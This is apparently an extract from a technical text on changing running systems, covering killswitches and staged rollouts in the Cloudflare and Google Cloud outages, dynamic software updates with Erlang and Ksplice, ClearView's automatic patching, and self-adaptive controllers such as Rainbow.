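The size of Cloudflare's buffer was a setting, so engineers could change it without writing a new firewall. Such a number is a *threshold*, a value that the program compares with something it measures, such as the length of a request or the time since the last reply. Another common setting is a *feature flag*, which determines whether a piece of code runs and for whom. Engineers can install new code with its flag off, then turn the flag on for their colleagues, then for 1% of customers, and then gradually for more. If something goes wrong, they turn it off again. A *killswitch* is a flag kept mainly for turning code off when something goes wrong.

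A flag switches between two paths through the code, so both must work for as long as the flag exists. Old flags can be a hazard, as the trading firm Knight Capital discovered in 2012 when it reused one that still activated forgotten code.

To change a setting across a large network, an engineer enters the new value once in a central store, which copies it to every machine. Each running program reads its local copy when it handles the next request. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan the company published after its outages, describes a system called Quicksilver that delivers a new value to 90% of the company's servers within seconds. Customers use it when they add a security rule, and Cloudflare's engineers used it to change the company's own settings.

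Cloudflare treated new software much more carefully. Each team had to define which measurements would show that a release was working properly, how quickly it should spread, and what to do if it failed. The release went first to traffic from Cloudflare's employees, then to a growing share of customers, starting with non-paying ones. If a measurement showed a problem, the system restored the old version automatically. This process, called a staged rollout, limits the harm a bad change can do, but it also delays useful changes.

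### The outage of 5 December 2025

In the first week of December, someone disclosed a critical flaw in React Server Components, software that many websites use. Cloudflare (2025) published an account of what followed on the day of the outage:

1. Engineers began enlarging the firewall's buffer from 128 KB to 1 MB, so that it could inspect everything Next.js accepts by default. They did this in stages.
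2. They noticed that an internal tool for testing new firewall rules couldn't handle the larger buffer. No customer's traffic depended on the tool, so they decided to turn it off.
3. They turned it off with a killswitch. The new value spread through the global configuration system, which had no stages.
4. On servers with an older version of the company's *proxy*, the program that handles requests on behalf of websites, the killswitch exposed a fault. These servers began answering requests with an error message.

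Each firewall rule selects requests and applies an action to them, such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" runs a second set of rules, and the testing tool used it to try out new rules. Engineers had used the killswitch successfully in earlier incidents, though never on an "execute" rule, and on 5 December they followed the standard procedure for it.

The killswitch worked as intended at first, because the proxy skipped the rule and didn't run the test rules. The failure came a moment later, when the proxy gathered the results. The code was in the programming language Lua, and without the details of where the results come from, it looked like this:

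```
if rule_result.action == "execute" then
  rule_result.execute.results = ...
end
```

Here `rule_result` is a record of what happened to one rule. The first line checks whether the rule's action is "execute". If it is, the second line stores the results of the second set of rules in a part of the record that is also named `execute`. This part exists only if the rule has actually run. The record of a skipped rule still gives "execute" as its action, so it passes the check, but it has no such part. Lua represents a missing value as `nil`, and a program that tries to use `nil` as if it were a record gets an error. The proxy then gave up on the visitor's request. A longer first line would have avoided this:

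```
if rule_result.action == "execute" and rule_result.execute then
```

The fault had been in the code for years, but it was harmless as long as every "execute" rule ran, and every one had run until that morning. The error handlers that Yuan and colleagues studied often failed because they had rarely run. The code behind an intervention point can have the same weakness, since people tend to use intervention points only in unusual situations.

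The outage affected customers whose sites ran on the older proxy and used Cloudflare's standard set of rules, who accounted for about 28% of the company's HTTP traffic. The killswitch took effect at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and by 09:12 everything was working. The fast configuration system spread both the fault and the fix in about a minute. Staff spent most of the remaining time working out what to reverse and getting access to the tools to do it. According to Cloudflare, its own security systems kept some of them from those tools.

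Losing 28% of traffic for 25 minutes is equivalent to losing all of it for seven minutes. If the change had first gone to one server in a hundred, and staff had taken just as long to reverse it, the loss would have been equivalent to losing all traffic for about four seconds.

Some killswitches should still take effect everywhere at once. Suppose a faulty feature breaks 10% of requests on every server. If engineers turn it off gradually over an hour, it stays on for half an hour on the average server, which is equivalent to losing all traffic for three minutes. Turning it off everywhere at once avoids this loss but risks an outage like that of 5 December, which was equivalent to losing all traffic for seven minutes. The immediate change is the better choice unless the risk of such an outage exceeds three in seven, or about 43%. On 5 December, however, the testing tool wasn't harming any customers.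 Turning it off in stages would at worst have delayed the larger buffer a little, so even a small risk of an outage was a good reason to go slowly.

The company had suffered a longer outage on 18 November. Cloudflare (2025) reported that day that a change to database permissions had caused a query to return duplicate rows. The results went into a file of traits that Cloudflare's software uses to recognise automated visitors. The file normally listed about 60 traits, but it now exceeded the software's limit of 200, and servers throughout the network crashed as they loaded it. Cloudflare produced a new file every five minutes, and at first only some were bad, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed, and staff suspected an attack. After about three hours, they ended the worst of the outage by restoring an old file. The newer proxy, written in Rust, had crashed, while the older one had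 kept running but given every visitor the same score. In December the older proxy failed and the newer one kept running, so neither version was safe from bad settings. After the November outage, Cloudflare promised remedies including "more global kill switches for features".

### The missing flag at Google Cloud

Google Cloud, which rents computing power to other companies, had an outage on 12 June 2025 that affected dozens of its services in every region. The cause was similar to that of Cloudflare's outage, but a killswitch ended this one instead of starting it. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, and Willison (2025) quote Google's incident report at length.

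The failure occurred in Service Control, a system that checks whether requests to Google's services are within each customer's limits. On 29 May engineers added code for a new kind of check and rolled it out region by region. The code ran only when it received a certain kind of policy, and none arrived during the rollout, so everything appeared healthy. On 12 June someone entered such a policy with unintended blank fields, and Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. The new code tried to use a missing value, and Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region.

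In its report, Google blames the code's lack of error handling and of a feature flag, which Google would have turned on gradually, region by region, starting with its own internal projects. The code did have what Google calls a red button, which could turn off that part of the system. According to BTW Media's *One policy every region*, engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes, had the button ready about 25 minutes in, and had applied it everywhere by about 40 minutes. Smaller regions then began to recover. In some larger ones, so many restarting copies of Service Control queried the database at once that they overloaded it. Google hadn't programmed them to wait for random, increasingly long periods before retrying.

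Google said a flag would have let it catch the fault in staging, its trial phase. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures on his blog Surfing Complexity, asks how the company can know this, since the fault didn't appear until two weeks after the new code was in place. His doubt seems justified. The flag would have limited the damage to one region if the faulty policy had arrived while the flag was on only there, but it would have made no difference if the policy had arrived after engineers had turned the flag on everywhere.

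Hochstein calls such a fault a land mine. A staged rollout can detect only what happens during the rollout. If one request in a million triggers a fault and the first stage handles 100,000 requests, the fault has about a 10% chance of appearing in that stage. Waiting longer at each stage helps with this kind of fault, but not with one that depends on an event that hasn't happened yet. Google therefore also has to stage the data that activates the code, and it says in its report that it will replicate such data in increments and leave time to check it. Hochstein wonders whether the resulting differences between regions will cause a future outage.

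### More controls, more ways to fail

In *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), Hochstein calls himself "a huge fan of killswitches". He argues that systems will inevitably behave in ways their builders didn't expect, and that operators can cope better when they have more ways to alter a running system. But each of these controls adds complexity, which can create unforeseen failures. He thinks engineers can only trade some risks for others. Cloudflare took a risk by changing its firewall, but leaving its customers open to attack would also have been risky.

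In his article on the Google outage, Hochstein goes further and conjectures that once a system is fairly reliable, most of its major incidents will involve either a person's attempt to deal with a minor incident or unexpected behaviour by a part whose main purpose is to make the system more reliable. The outage of 5 December fits the second description. He says he can't tell whether the Google outage does, because that depends on what the new checks were for.

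We can't tell from public reports whether he is right about most incidents. Companies publish reports when a killswitch causes an outage, but seldom when one prevents an outage, so the reports make these controls look more dangerous than they are. Cloudflare's killswitch had worked a number of times before it failed. Hochstein's two types of cause are also broad, since large systems contain many parts meant to improve reliability. His conjecture is more useful as advice about where to look for faults than as a reason to build fewer controls.

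Some readers took two outages within three weeks as evidence that Cloudflare was getting worse. Hochstein warns against this with a calculation. If twelve plane crashes fall at random over a year, the probability that each month has exactly one is:

12! / 12^12 ≈ 0.00005

Clusters are therefore normal even when nothing has changed, but the calculation assumes that the events are independent. These outages had a common cause, the system that sent settings everywhere at once, so Cloudflare had good reason to look for a connection.

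A control can also fail because it depends on the system it is supposed to control. Harness, which sells a feature-flag service, runs on Google Cloud. After Google's outage in June, Harness's flag service took longer to recover than its other services because customers' programs kept retrying and overloaded it. On 18 November, many Cloudflare customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's bot-detection product, which was also down.

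### Cloudflare's repairs

After the December outage, Cloudflare paused other work to make three changes. It would send out settings in stages, as it already did with software. It would make each part of its network respond sensibly when another part failed. It would improve its "break glass" procedures, which give certain staff extra access in an emergency. Cloudflare set a deadline of the end of March 2026. It observed that near-instant changes were often useful but rarely necessary.

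The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare's latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* (2025) argues that rolling out settings changes in stages makes little sense for small firms, because the system for doing so is expensive to build and slows down every later change. It also shows that spreading a system out doesn't make it safe if every part changes at once. Datadog, which monitors other companies' software, ran its machines with three cloud providers, but in 2023 the machines installed the same operating-system update within the same period. The resulting outage cost Datadog $5 million.

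Work meant to make changes safer caused an outage at Cloudflare on 20 February 2026. Some customers bring their own internet addresses, in blocks called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces to other networks that it can deliver traffic to those addresses. Staff had been removing unwanted prefixes by hand. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that engineers wrote a task to automate this and replace risky manual changes with safer ones. The task was meant to request only the prefixes awaiting deletion. It sent the name of that option, `pending_delete`, without a value, so the receiving program ignored the option and returned every prefix, and the task began deleting them all.

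It worked through the list gradually, which again limited the damage. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 prefixes. But turning off a faulty feature doesn't reverse changes it has already made to lasting data. Stopping the task didn't restore what it had deleted, so recovery took more than four hours longer. Customers could put many prefixes back themselves, but for about 300 the task had also removed the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's services, and engineers had to send those settings to every machine again.

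Cloudflare announced in *Code Orange* (1 May 2026) that the work was complete. A new system, Snapstone, packages changes to settings, releases them in stages, and restores the old values if the network's health declines. Teams can use it for a data file like the one in November or a switch like the one in December. Most internal changes to settings no longer take effect everywhere at once.

If a Cloudflare program receives settings it can't read, it now keeps the last ones that worked, where possible. If it has none, it either lets traffic through with some function missing or stops it, depending on which Cloudflare considers less harmful. With the November file, the software would have kept its old list of traits. If it had lost that list, it would have let visitors through without recognising bots, leaving sites open but less protected.

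Cloudflare also set up backup ways for staff to access 18 important services, and on 7 April more than 200 people practised using them. This addresses one of the problems from December, since regular practice lets staff run emergency controls before an emergency.

Cloudflare also wrote down its engineering standards as rules, and AI tools now check all new code against them. One rule forbids the Rust command that crashed the newer proxy in November. Another requires each service to check that its dependencies are in an expected state. Cloudflare says these rules would have stopped both faults before they reached its network. That is plausible for these two faults, which its engineers had already studied, and for similar ones. The second rule is broader, but someone still has to define the expected state, which requires thinking of how the actual state might differ from it.

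## Changing the code of a running program

Filters and settings can keep faulty code from doing harm, but the fault stays in the program until someone replaces the code. Replacing it usually means stopping the program, installing a new version and restarting it, which discards everything the program held in memory. A *dynamic software update* replaces the code while the program keeps running, so users keep their connections and unfinished work.

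### Code, state and the function between them

We can write a running program as a pair (P, s), where P is its code and s is its current state. An update supplies new code, P′, and a function T, the *state transformer*, which converts the old state into the form the new code requires. Applying the update turns (P, s) into (P′, T(s)).

A running program's state includes the *call stack*, a list of the functions that have started but not yet finished. In most update systems, a function in progress when the update arrives finishes running its old code, and only later calls use the new code.

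*A formal framework for on-line software version change* (Gupta, Jalote and Barua, 1996) gives a general definition of a valid update. The program may go through a period of transition after the update, but it must eventually reach a state that the new version could have reached if started from scratch.

Suppose a library's server keeps a list of loans in memory. Each loan is a record with two fields, and this function creates it:

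```
function lend(reader, book):
    loan = {reader, book}
    print_slip(loan)
    add loan to loans
```

The library decides to let readers renew a book twice, so the new version needs a third field to count renewals. The new `lend` creates each loan with a count of 0, and a new function uses the count:

```
function renew(loan):
    if loan.renewals < 2:
        extend the loan by two weeks
        loan.renewals = loan.renewals + 1
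```

The state transformer goes through the list and gives every existing loan a count of 0.

If the update arrives while the server is waiting for a request, it is valid immediately. The update adds the third field to every loan in the list, and the new version could have produced the same list by lending the same books.

Suppose the update arrives while the old `lend` is printing a slip. The function has created a loan with two fields but hasn't added it to the list, so the transformer misses it. The old function then finishes and adds its two-field loan to a list that the new code will read. When the reader tries to renew the book, `renew` tries to read a count that doesn't exist and fails, much as Cloudflare's proxy did. If the reader returns the book without renewing it, nobody will notice the fault, so a test could easily miss it.

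### Why no procedure can approve every update

Gupta and his co-authors showed that validity is undecidable in general, which means that no procedure can determine correctly, for every update, whether it is valid. A short construction based on the halting problem shows why:

1. Choose any program A and any input i.
2. Write a new version, P′, with a variable called `mode`. When P′ starts from scratch, it sets `mode` to "ready" and waits for ever. If it finds `mode` set to "converted", it runs A on i, clears its memory, sets `mode` to "ready" and then waits.
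3. Write a state transformer that sets `mode` to "converted", and apply the update to any running program.
4. If A stops on i, the program ends up ready and waiting, exactly as it would after a fresh start, so the update is valid. If A runs for ever, `mode` stays at "converted". A fresh start never produces that state, so the update is invalid.

A procedure that could determine whether any given update is valid would therefore solve the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out only a procedure that works in all cases. Gupta and colleagues also worked out conditions that guarantee an update is valid in programs built from functions that call one another, though an update that fails them may still be valid.

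The definition is open to criticism. *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates* (Hayden, Magill and colleagues, 2012) tests it on vsftpd, a file server whose version 1.1.2 introduced a limit on connections from any one computer. Suppose the limit is five and one computer already has eight connections open. Users would expect an update to leave all eight open, but if they stay open indefinitely, the server never reaches a state that the new version could have reached by itself, so the update is invalid under the definition. An update that disconnected every user would be valid, but an operator who accepted that could restart the server instead.

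Hayden and colleagues conclude that programmers should specify what each update has to preserve. For a database that stores values under names, a programmer might require that a client can store a value, do any number of other things, and still retrieve the value, no matter when the update occurs. Their tool merges the old version, the new version and the state transformer into one program that can switch versions at any permitted moment. Existing analysis tools can then check the merged program.

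They tried this on updates between releases of Redis, a widely used database, and on two small programs of their own. The analysis tools found mistakes in the state transformers, including some the team made by accident. Checking a merged program took about four times as long as checking a single version. The method covers only programs that do one thing at a time and leaves out a server's networking code, but it tests the part of an update that programmers have to write by hand.

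### Choosing the moment

Many update systems also restrict when an update may happen. A common rule is to wait until no function that is about to change is on the call stack. This rule would have prevented the library's failure, because the system would have waited for `lend` to finish.

The rule doesn't prevent every problem. Between two versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, developers moved an important check on the user from the second of two functions to the first. If the update happens after the old first function has run but before the new second function starts, neither performs the check. The rule would allow this update because neither function is in progress when it happens. Ginseng, an update system for C programs, lets programmers mark the two calls as a unit that no update may interrupt.

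Programmers can instead mark the *update points* themselves, usually at the top of the loop in which a server waits for its next request. The server is between requests there, so it has few half-built records and few functions in progress. Hayden, Smith and colleagues compared this approach with automatic rules in *Evaluating Dynamic Software Update Safety using Systematic Testing*. The rules prevented most failures, but only the hand-picked points prevented all of them, and programs still reached those points often enough to update promptly.

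Changing the code of a running program requires some preparation. *Clear, Correct, and Efficient Dynamic Software Updates* (Hayden, 2012) presents Kitsune, a system that lets developers build updating into a C program as one of its features, without having to know what any future update will contain. Hayden used it on five popular programs, which needed few changes and ran at essentially the same speed as before.

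### Erlang's two versions of a module

Engineers at Ericsson designed the programming language Erlang for telephone exchanges, which have to keep carrying calls while they receive new software. An Erlang program consists of many small processes that each have their own memory and communicate by sending messages. The code is divided into modules, and the system can hold two versions of a module at once.

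In Erlang, the central part of the library's server might look like this:

```
loop(Loans) ->
    receive
        {lend, Reader, Book} -> loop([{Reader, Book} | Loans]);
        upgrade              -> loans:convert(Loans)
    end.
```

The process waits for a message. If someone borrows a book, it adds the loan to the front of the list and calls `loop` again to wait for the next message. An update then works as follows:

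1. An engineer loads a new version of the module, which is named `loans`. The system makes this the current version and keeps the previous one as the old version.
2. The process continues in the old version. The call to `loop` gives only the name of a function, so it stays in the version that made it.
3. The engineer sends the message `upgrade`. The call to `loans:convert` gives the name of the module as well, and such calls always go to the current version. The new `convert` function adds a renewal count of 0 to every loan and then calls the new `loop`.
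4. Once no process is using the old version, the engineer can remove it.

The switch happens between messages, so it can't interrupt a loan partway through. The module's author chose this timing when she wrote the call to `loans:convert`, without knowing what the new function would do.

At most two versions of the code can be loaded at once. Before loading a third, the engineer has to remove the oldest, which means either killing any process still running it or waiting until no process is. Processes also switch at different times, so a process on the new version may send a message that one on the old version can't interpret. Engineers therefore have to plan for a period when both versions work side by side.

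### Redirecting functions in the Linux kernel

The *kernel* is the central part of an operating system, and a fault in it can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Linux's developers hadn't prepared their kernel for updates as Erlang programmers prepare their modules. Arnold and Kaashoek, in *Ksplice* (2009), described a way to update it anyway, starting from an ordinary security patch:

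1. Ksplice compiles the kernel twice, once without the patch and once with it, and picks out every function whose compiled code differs.
2. It loads the new versions of these functions into the running kernel's memory, where nothing uses them yet.
3. It compares the code already in memory with the unpatched version it has just compiled, and abandons the update if they don't match.
4. It stops all the processors for a moment and examines every call stack. If any function that is about to change is in progress, it lets the kernel continue and tries again shortly afterwards. After several failures it gives up.
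5. If the stacks are clear, it writes a jump instruction at the start of each old function, which sends every later call to the new one. Removing the jumps reverses the update.

The interruption lasts about 0.7 milliseconds, and programs and network connections carry on afterwards.

Ksplice compares compiled code because the source code may not show every function that a patch affects. Compilers often copy the body of a short function into the functions that call it, to save time when the program runs. A jump at the start of the original function would leave those copies unchanged. Of the 64 patches that Arnold and Kaashoek tested, 20 altered a function that the compiler had copied in this way, although programmers had asked for the copying in only four cases.

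The 64 patches fixed every documented flaw from May 2005 to May 2008 that affected Linux on 32-bit PC processors and could do more than make a machine unavailable. Arnold and Kaashoek applied each patch to a running kernel, then stress-tested the kernel. They also found working attacks for four of the flaws and confirmed that each succeeded before the update and failed after it.

Ksplice could apply 56 of the patches, or 88%, without any new code. The other eight changed the meaning of data already in memory, so each needed a state transformer. Seven changed the initial values of some data and needed between 1 and 34 lines of code. The eighth added a field to a record, as in the library example, and needed 48 lines. That patch stored the new field separately so the existing records didn't have to grow.

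These results depend on the kind of patch. Developers try to change as little as possible when they fix a security flaw, and 35 of the 64 patches changed five lines or fewer. Arnold and Kaashoek didn't test new kernel releases, which change far more. A person also has to check whether each patch changes the meaning of any data, though this usually takes no more than a few minutes. Ksplice can't automatically replace a function that is always in progress, such as the one in which sleeping tasks wait for their turn on the processor.

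Oracle bought the company behind Ksplice in 2011. Red Hat and SUSE, which sell their own versions of Linux, developed similar systems, and in April 2015 the kernel's developers included a common foundation for them, *livepatch*, in Linux 4.0. Livepatch diverts calls using space that the compiler leaves at the start of each function for a tracing tool. Later versions move one task at a time to the new code, instead of stopping the whole machine to check every stack. A task moves when the task's stack contains none of the old functions or when it leaves the kernel to return to an ordinary program.

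Moving tasks to the new code individually avoids a pause, but old and new code run side by side until the last task has moved, and a task that sleeps inside an old function can delay the switch for a long time. This method also requires the kernel to read its own call stacks reliably. Parts of the kernel written in assembly language didn't always leave the necessary records, so developers had to write a tool to check the compiled code for gaps.

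### Patches that nobody wrote

With Erlang and Ksplice, a person has to understand the fault and write the new code before the update can begin. Perkins, Kim and colleagues, in *Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software* (2009), tried to automate this part too. Their system, ClearView, works on Windows programs without access to their source code:

1. While the program is working normally, ClearView records the values it handles and looks for rules that always hold, such as "this number is never below 1". Perkins and colleagues call these rules *invariants*.
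2. A monitor watches for two kinds of failure: an attempt to execute code from an unauthorised place, and an attempt to write outside a block of memory. If it detects either, it shuts the program down before the attack can take effect.
3. After the first failure, ClearView adds code that checks the rules near the point of failure. When the failure has happened twice more, it selects the rules that the program broke just beforehand but never broke in normal use.
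4. For each of these rules, it generates patches that force the program to obey it.
5. It tries the patches one at a time in the running program and keeps the one with the best record.

A patch gains a point each time it succeeds and loses one each time it fails, and it also holds a bonus until its first failure. A patch counts as successful if the program runs for ten seconds without failing or crashing, but ClearView goes on watching and can withdraw it later. Here are three of the faults it patched in the web browser Firefox:

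| Fault | Rule that ClearView had learned | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox calculates a negative length for a piece of text, and the copying function treats it as an enormous positive one | The length is at least 1 | Set the length to 1 |
| Firefox calculates a negative position in a list and fetches an attacker's data from outside it | The position is at least 0 | Set the position to 0 |
| Firefox doesn't check an object's type and calls an attacker's code | This call goes only to functions already seen there | Skip the call |

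DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid the security company Sparta to attack ClearView. Eleven Sparta engineers formed a *red team*, a group that plays the enemy, and another organisation, Mitre, acted as referee. The team received ClearView's source code, its documentation and its makers' list of its weaknesses. In February 2008 it attacked a group of computers running Firefox 1.0.0 with ten exploits, each of which could take over an unprotected copy.

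ClearView blocked all ten attacks and found patches for seven that let Firefox survive the attack and keep working. Finding a patch took 4.9 minutes on average. Perkins and colleagues compare this with the average of 28 days that developers take to write and distribute a fix, although a developer's fix is meant to remove the fault itself. Once a patch had worked on one machine, ClearView could send it to others that hadn't been attacked yet.

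The red team also tried to make ClearView harm its users. It had chosen 57 harmless web pages that ClearView's makers hadn't seen. None of the pages triggered an unnecessary patch, and the patched browser displayed them all correctly. Some patches that ClearView tried made Firefox crash, but ClearView discarded them.

Two of the three missing patches needed only small changes. In one case ClearView had searched too few functions for rules, and in the other it had observed too little normal behaviour to learn the right rule. The third patch needed a rule about the sum of several lengths, but ClearView could only compare one quantity with another.

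The test favoured ClearView in some ways. Its makers had trained it only on the parts of Firefox with known flaws, using twelve web pages chosen to exercise them. Even so, learning increased the time to load the twelve pages from 5.2 seconds to 1,600. With all its protection on, ClearView tripled page loading times compared with ordinary Firefox. Perkins and colleagues suggest sharing the learning among many machines, but every user would still have slower browsing.

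A program that survives an attack may still produce the wrong result. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, credit ClearView with nine successful patches, including two that came after the test, and judge at least four of them correct. Martin Rinard worked on both this paper and the ClearView paper, so the assessment isn't independent. Setting a length to 1 may be acceptable in a browser, where the worst result is a garbled page, but a wrong number in a payment system isn't acceptable. Perkins and colleagues recommend the method for programs that must stay available and can tolerate some variation in their results.

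Qi and colleagues were much harsher about systems that repair source code and accept any patch that passes the program's tests. They found that one of these, GenProg, had produced correct patches for only two of 105 faults, not the 55 reported. Some of the tests checked only whether the program ended without reporting an error, and most of the patches that passed just deleted part of what the program did. Some introduced new security flaws. ClearView's ten-second trial isn't a strict test either, so the red team's 57 pages are better evidence for its patches than its scores are. Patches written by a language model call for the same caution if the only evidence for them is that they pass the tests.

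### Restarting machines one at a time

Many engineers would avoid all this by using a *rolling restart*. They take one server out of service, let the others handle its work, install and start the new version, check its health, and move on to the next server. With 20 servers at five minutes each, this takes 100 minutes, and the service never loses more than a twentieth of its capacity.

Each server begins in the new version's own starting state, so operators don't risk an error in a state transformer or have to find a safe moment to update. The restart also works as a staged rollout, since problems with a bad version will usually appear on the first few machines. It also confirms that each server can still start, which is uncertain after three years of running. These are good reasons to prefer restarts for a website that keeps its lasting data in a separate database.

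But even with a restart, data still has to be converted. During the rollout, old and new servers share one database. An old server may add a loan without a renewal count, and a new server may then try to renew it. The engineers have to make the new code accept both kinds of record, or add the renewal-count field to the database before installing any code that uses it.

Arnold and Kaashoek point out that even with spare machines, a reboot can briefly interrupt service or cause unexpected complications, so administrators usually schedule and supervise it. Many put it off, which leaves the flaw unpatched until they reboot.

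The delay is worst when a server handles long-running work. If connections stay open for up to 12 hours and engineers wait for them to finish, restarting 20 servers one after another could take ten days. A patent, *Method of operating a data processing system having a dynamic software update facility*, describes a faster method that uses two copies of a system. Engineers change the idle copy and then send all new work to it, while the other copy finishes the work it has already started. This would take 12 hours at most, but it requires enough equipment to run both copies, and users with open connections stay on the faulty version until they finish.

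When a machine works alone, no other machine can take over while it restarts. If a single computer controls a production line, restarting it stops the line, whereas a Ksplice update would interrupt it for less than a thousandth of a second. Restarting a spacecraft's computer also interrupts its work, and nobody can reach the spacecraft if the computer fails to start again. An unnecessary restart is therefore hard to justify, although controllers can make a necessary one safer by choosing a quiet moment and keeping an older version of the software on board, as Pathfinder's controllers did when they patched its software.

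Administrators who have a choice can use both methods. They can apply a live patch the same day to close a dangerous flaw, first on a few machines and then on the rest, and do a rolling restart later when it is convenient. They should also install the corrected kernel on disk, because Ksplice changes only the copy in memory, and a machine that loses power would otherwise start up with the old flaw.

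## Who intervenes: automatic controllers and human operators

Intervening in a running program means noticing a problem, choosing a change and making it. Engineers did all three in most of the cases so far, but ClearView patched Firefox without their help, and Cloudflare's release system automatically restored old software when a measurement got worse. An automatic controller can act within seconds at any time of day, but only in ways its builders provided for. If a problem arises that nobody foresaw, a person can work out a response, though this may take an hour.

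### The control loop

In October 2001 IBM warned that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to install, adjust and repair. Two of its researchers, Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess, described a remedy in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003). They argued that designers were less and less able to anticipate how the parts of a large system would interact, so systems would have to deal with the resulting problems while running. The name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat without conscious effort.

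In their design, a separate program called the manager looks after an ordinary program or machine by repeating four steps:

1. It monitors the program and its surroundings by collecting measurements.
2. It analyses the measurements to find out whether something is wrong.
3. It plans a change.
4. It executes the plan, then returns to monitoring and measures the effect.

All four steps use a shared store of knowledge, such as which parts depend on which and what the owners want from the system.

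Kephart and Chess give the example of an accounting system that installs an upgrade of five modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find wrong output from three of them, and the system returns to its old version. It then uses its log files and its record of how the modules depend on one another to infer which of the three caused the trouble. It sends a report to a software developer, who writes the repair.

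### Why put the controller outside the program

Programmers can also build adaptation into the program itself. In *Rainbow*, Garlan, Cheng and colleagues (2004) name two common ways to do this: exceptions, which pass control to an error handler when something goes wrong, and fault-tolerant protocols. They object that such mechanisms are specific to one application and tightly bound to its code, which makes them laborious to build and hard to modify. These mechanisms also usually treat a fault only where it appears. For example, a program that waits too long for a server can try again, but from the inside it can't distinguish an overloaded server from a congested connection, and trying again adds to the load if the server is overloaded.

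An outside controller can compare measurements from the whole system. Its rules are in one place, where engineers can analyse and change them. Engineers can also reuse much of the controller for other systems, and they can add a controller to an old program whose source code they don't have.

Rainbow, the framework that Garlan and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University, keeps a simplified model of the running system. The model lists the parts, the connections between them, and properties such as each server's load. Small programs called probes take measurements, others combine the measurements and update the model, and Rainbow checks the model against a set of rules. One of the rules, slightly simplified, looks like this:

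```
if response_time(client) >= maximum:
    group = the servers that client uses
    if load(group) > load_limit:
        add a server to group
    else if bandwidth(client, group) < bandwidth_limit:
        move client to the best other group
    else:
        report that no repair was found
```

The model also contains constraints, such as a rule that every client must connect to exactly one group of servers. A change is valid only if the system still satisfies these constraints afterwards.

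Garlan and colleagues tested Rainbow on a deliberately overloaded network of five routers and 11 computers. Clients were supposed to get an answer within two seconds. Once a client's waiting time rose above that limit, it never came back down without Rainbow, but soon returned to normal with it. The team also applied the framework to a videoconferencing system. Of the prototype's 102,000 lines of code, only about 1,800 were specific to one system or the other.

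These results come from one application under loads that the team chose. Rainbow also needs intervention points in the system it controls, which the team assumed would exist. A separate test used an industrial system, from the company Critical Software, that monitors large networks of devices in renewable energy plants. An independent team of developers removed some of the system's built-in adaptation and reproduced its behaviour with Rainbow. The new version had important advantages for later maintenance and extension. This supports the claim that outside rules are easier to change, at least for behaviour that the company's programmers had already worked out.

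### A news site under load

Researchers test controllers on Znn.com, an imaginary news site whose administrators can add or remove servers and switch between pages with pictures and video and plain-text pages. Cheng and Schmerl describe two real cases as the motivation for it. On 17 August 2006, a break in a famous American murder case drew so many readers to the website of a local newspaper, the Rocky Mountain News, that it was overloaded. At 10:18 that morning, a page that was blank except for the weather took more than two minutes to load. Less than three weeks later, the death of the television naturalist Steve Irwin brought down the Australian Broadcasting Corporation's site, which came back a few hours later in a format that used less bandwidth.

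Suppose that Znn.com has four servers and can afford six. Each server can answer 100 requests a second with pictures, or 500 with text alone. Visitors normally send 300 requests a second, but after a piece of breaking news they send 1,500. One cycle of the loop then goes as follows:

1. Monitoring shows that the average response takes nine seconds, every server is fully loaded, and the connections have capacity to spare.
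2. The analysis compares nine seconds with the site's limit of two, and finds that the servers are the cause.
3. The planner considers the available changes. Six servers with pictures could answer only 600 requests a second, but the existing four could answer 2,000 with text, so it chooses text.
4. The controller sends each server the command to switch, and the next measurements show responses below two seconds.

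The site's owners want fast pages, low costs and good content, but in a surge they can't have all three. Cheng and Schmerl say few systems automate a choice between conflicting aims. For Znn.com, Rainbow gives each aim a weight and adds up each option's weighted scores. Suppose each option scores 1 or 0 on each aim, and the owners give speed a weight of 0.5, cost 0.2 and content 0.3.

| Option | Speed | Cost | Content | Total |
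|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six servers, pictures | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Four servers, text | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Six servers, text | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the owners had instead chosen weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the first option would win with a score of 0.7, and the controller would rent two more servers and leave the visitors waiting for pictures. Kephart and Chess warn about this kind of mistake. They expected self-managing systems to greatly reduce human errors, but also to magnify the consequences of any error people made in specifying the goals and to make such errors hard to trace.

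The controller also has to avoid restoring the pictures too early. When demand falls to 800 requests a second, the four servers are at only 40% of their capacity for text. A rule that restored the pictures whenever the load fell below 50% would overload the servers at once, because they can answer only 400 requests a second with pictures. The controller would switch back to text, the load would drop below 50% again, and the cycle would repeat. To prevent this, the controller has to calculate what the load would be with pictures before restoring them, which is one reason the loop needs a store of knowledge as well as measurements.

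A controller can also act on false measurements. If a broken probe reports that servers are idle during a surge, the controller may remove some of them. In *Testing the robustness of controllers for self-adaptive systems*, researchers fed altered measurements to the Rainbow controller at Znn.com to look for faults in its design, because hardly anyone had tested the robustness of such controllers even though many fields were coming to depend on them.

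### The controller's rules were written in advance too

One objection is that someone wrote the controller's rules before the surge, just as someone writes an error handler before the error. If we treat the site and its controller as one system, the switch to text is a built-in response, and the controller has the same limits as any other built-in response. For example, Rainbow's sample rule covers too much load and too little bandwidth. If the pages are slow because of a database fault, neither condition holds, and the rule ends without a repair.

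The rules refer to symptoms, so they cover many causes. The rule about response times would have worked for both the murder case and Irwin's death without anyone having to predict either. Pathfinder's built-in reset also responded to a symptom that could have many causes. The controller's advantage is that it can choose among several responses with the whole system in view, so it can often avoid anything as drastic as a restart.

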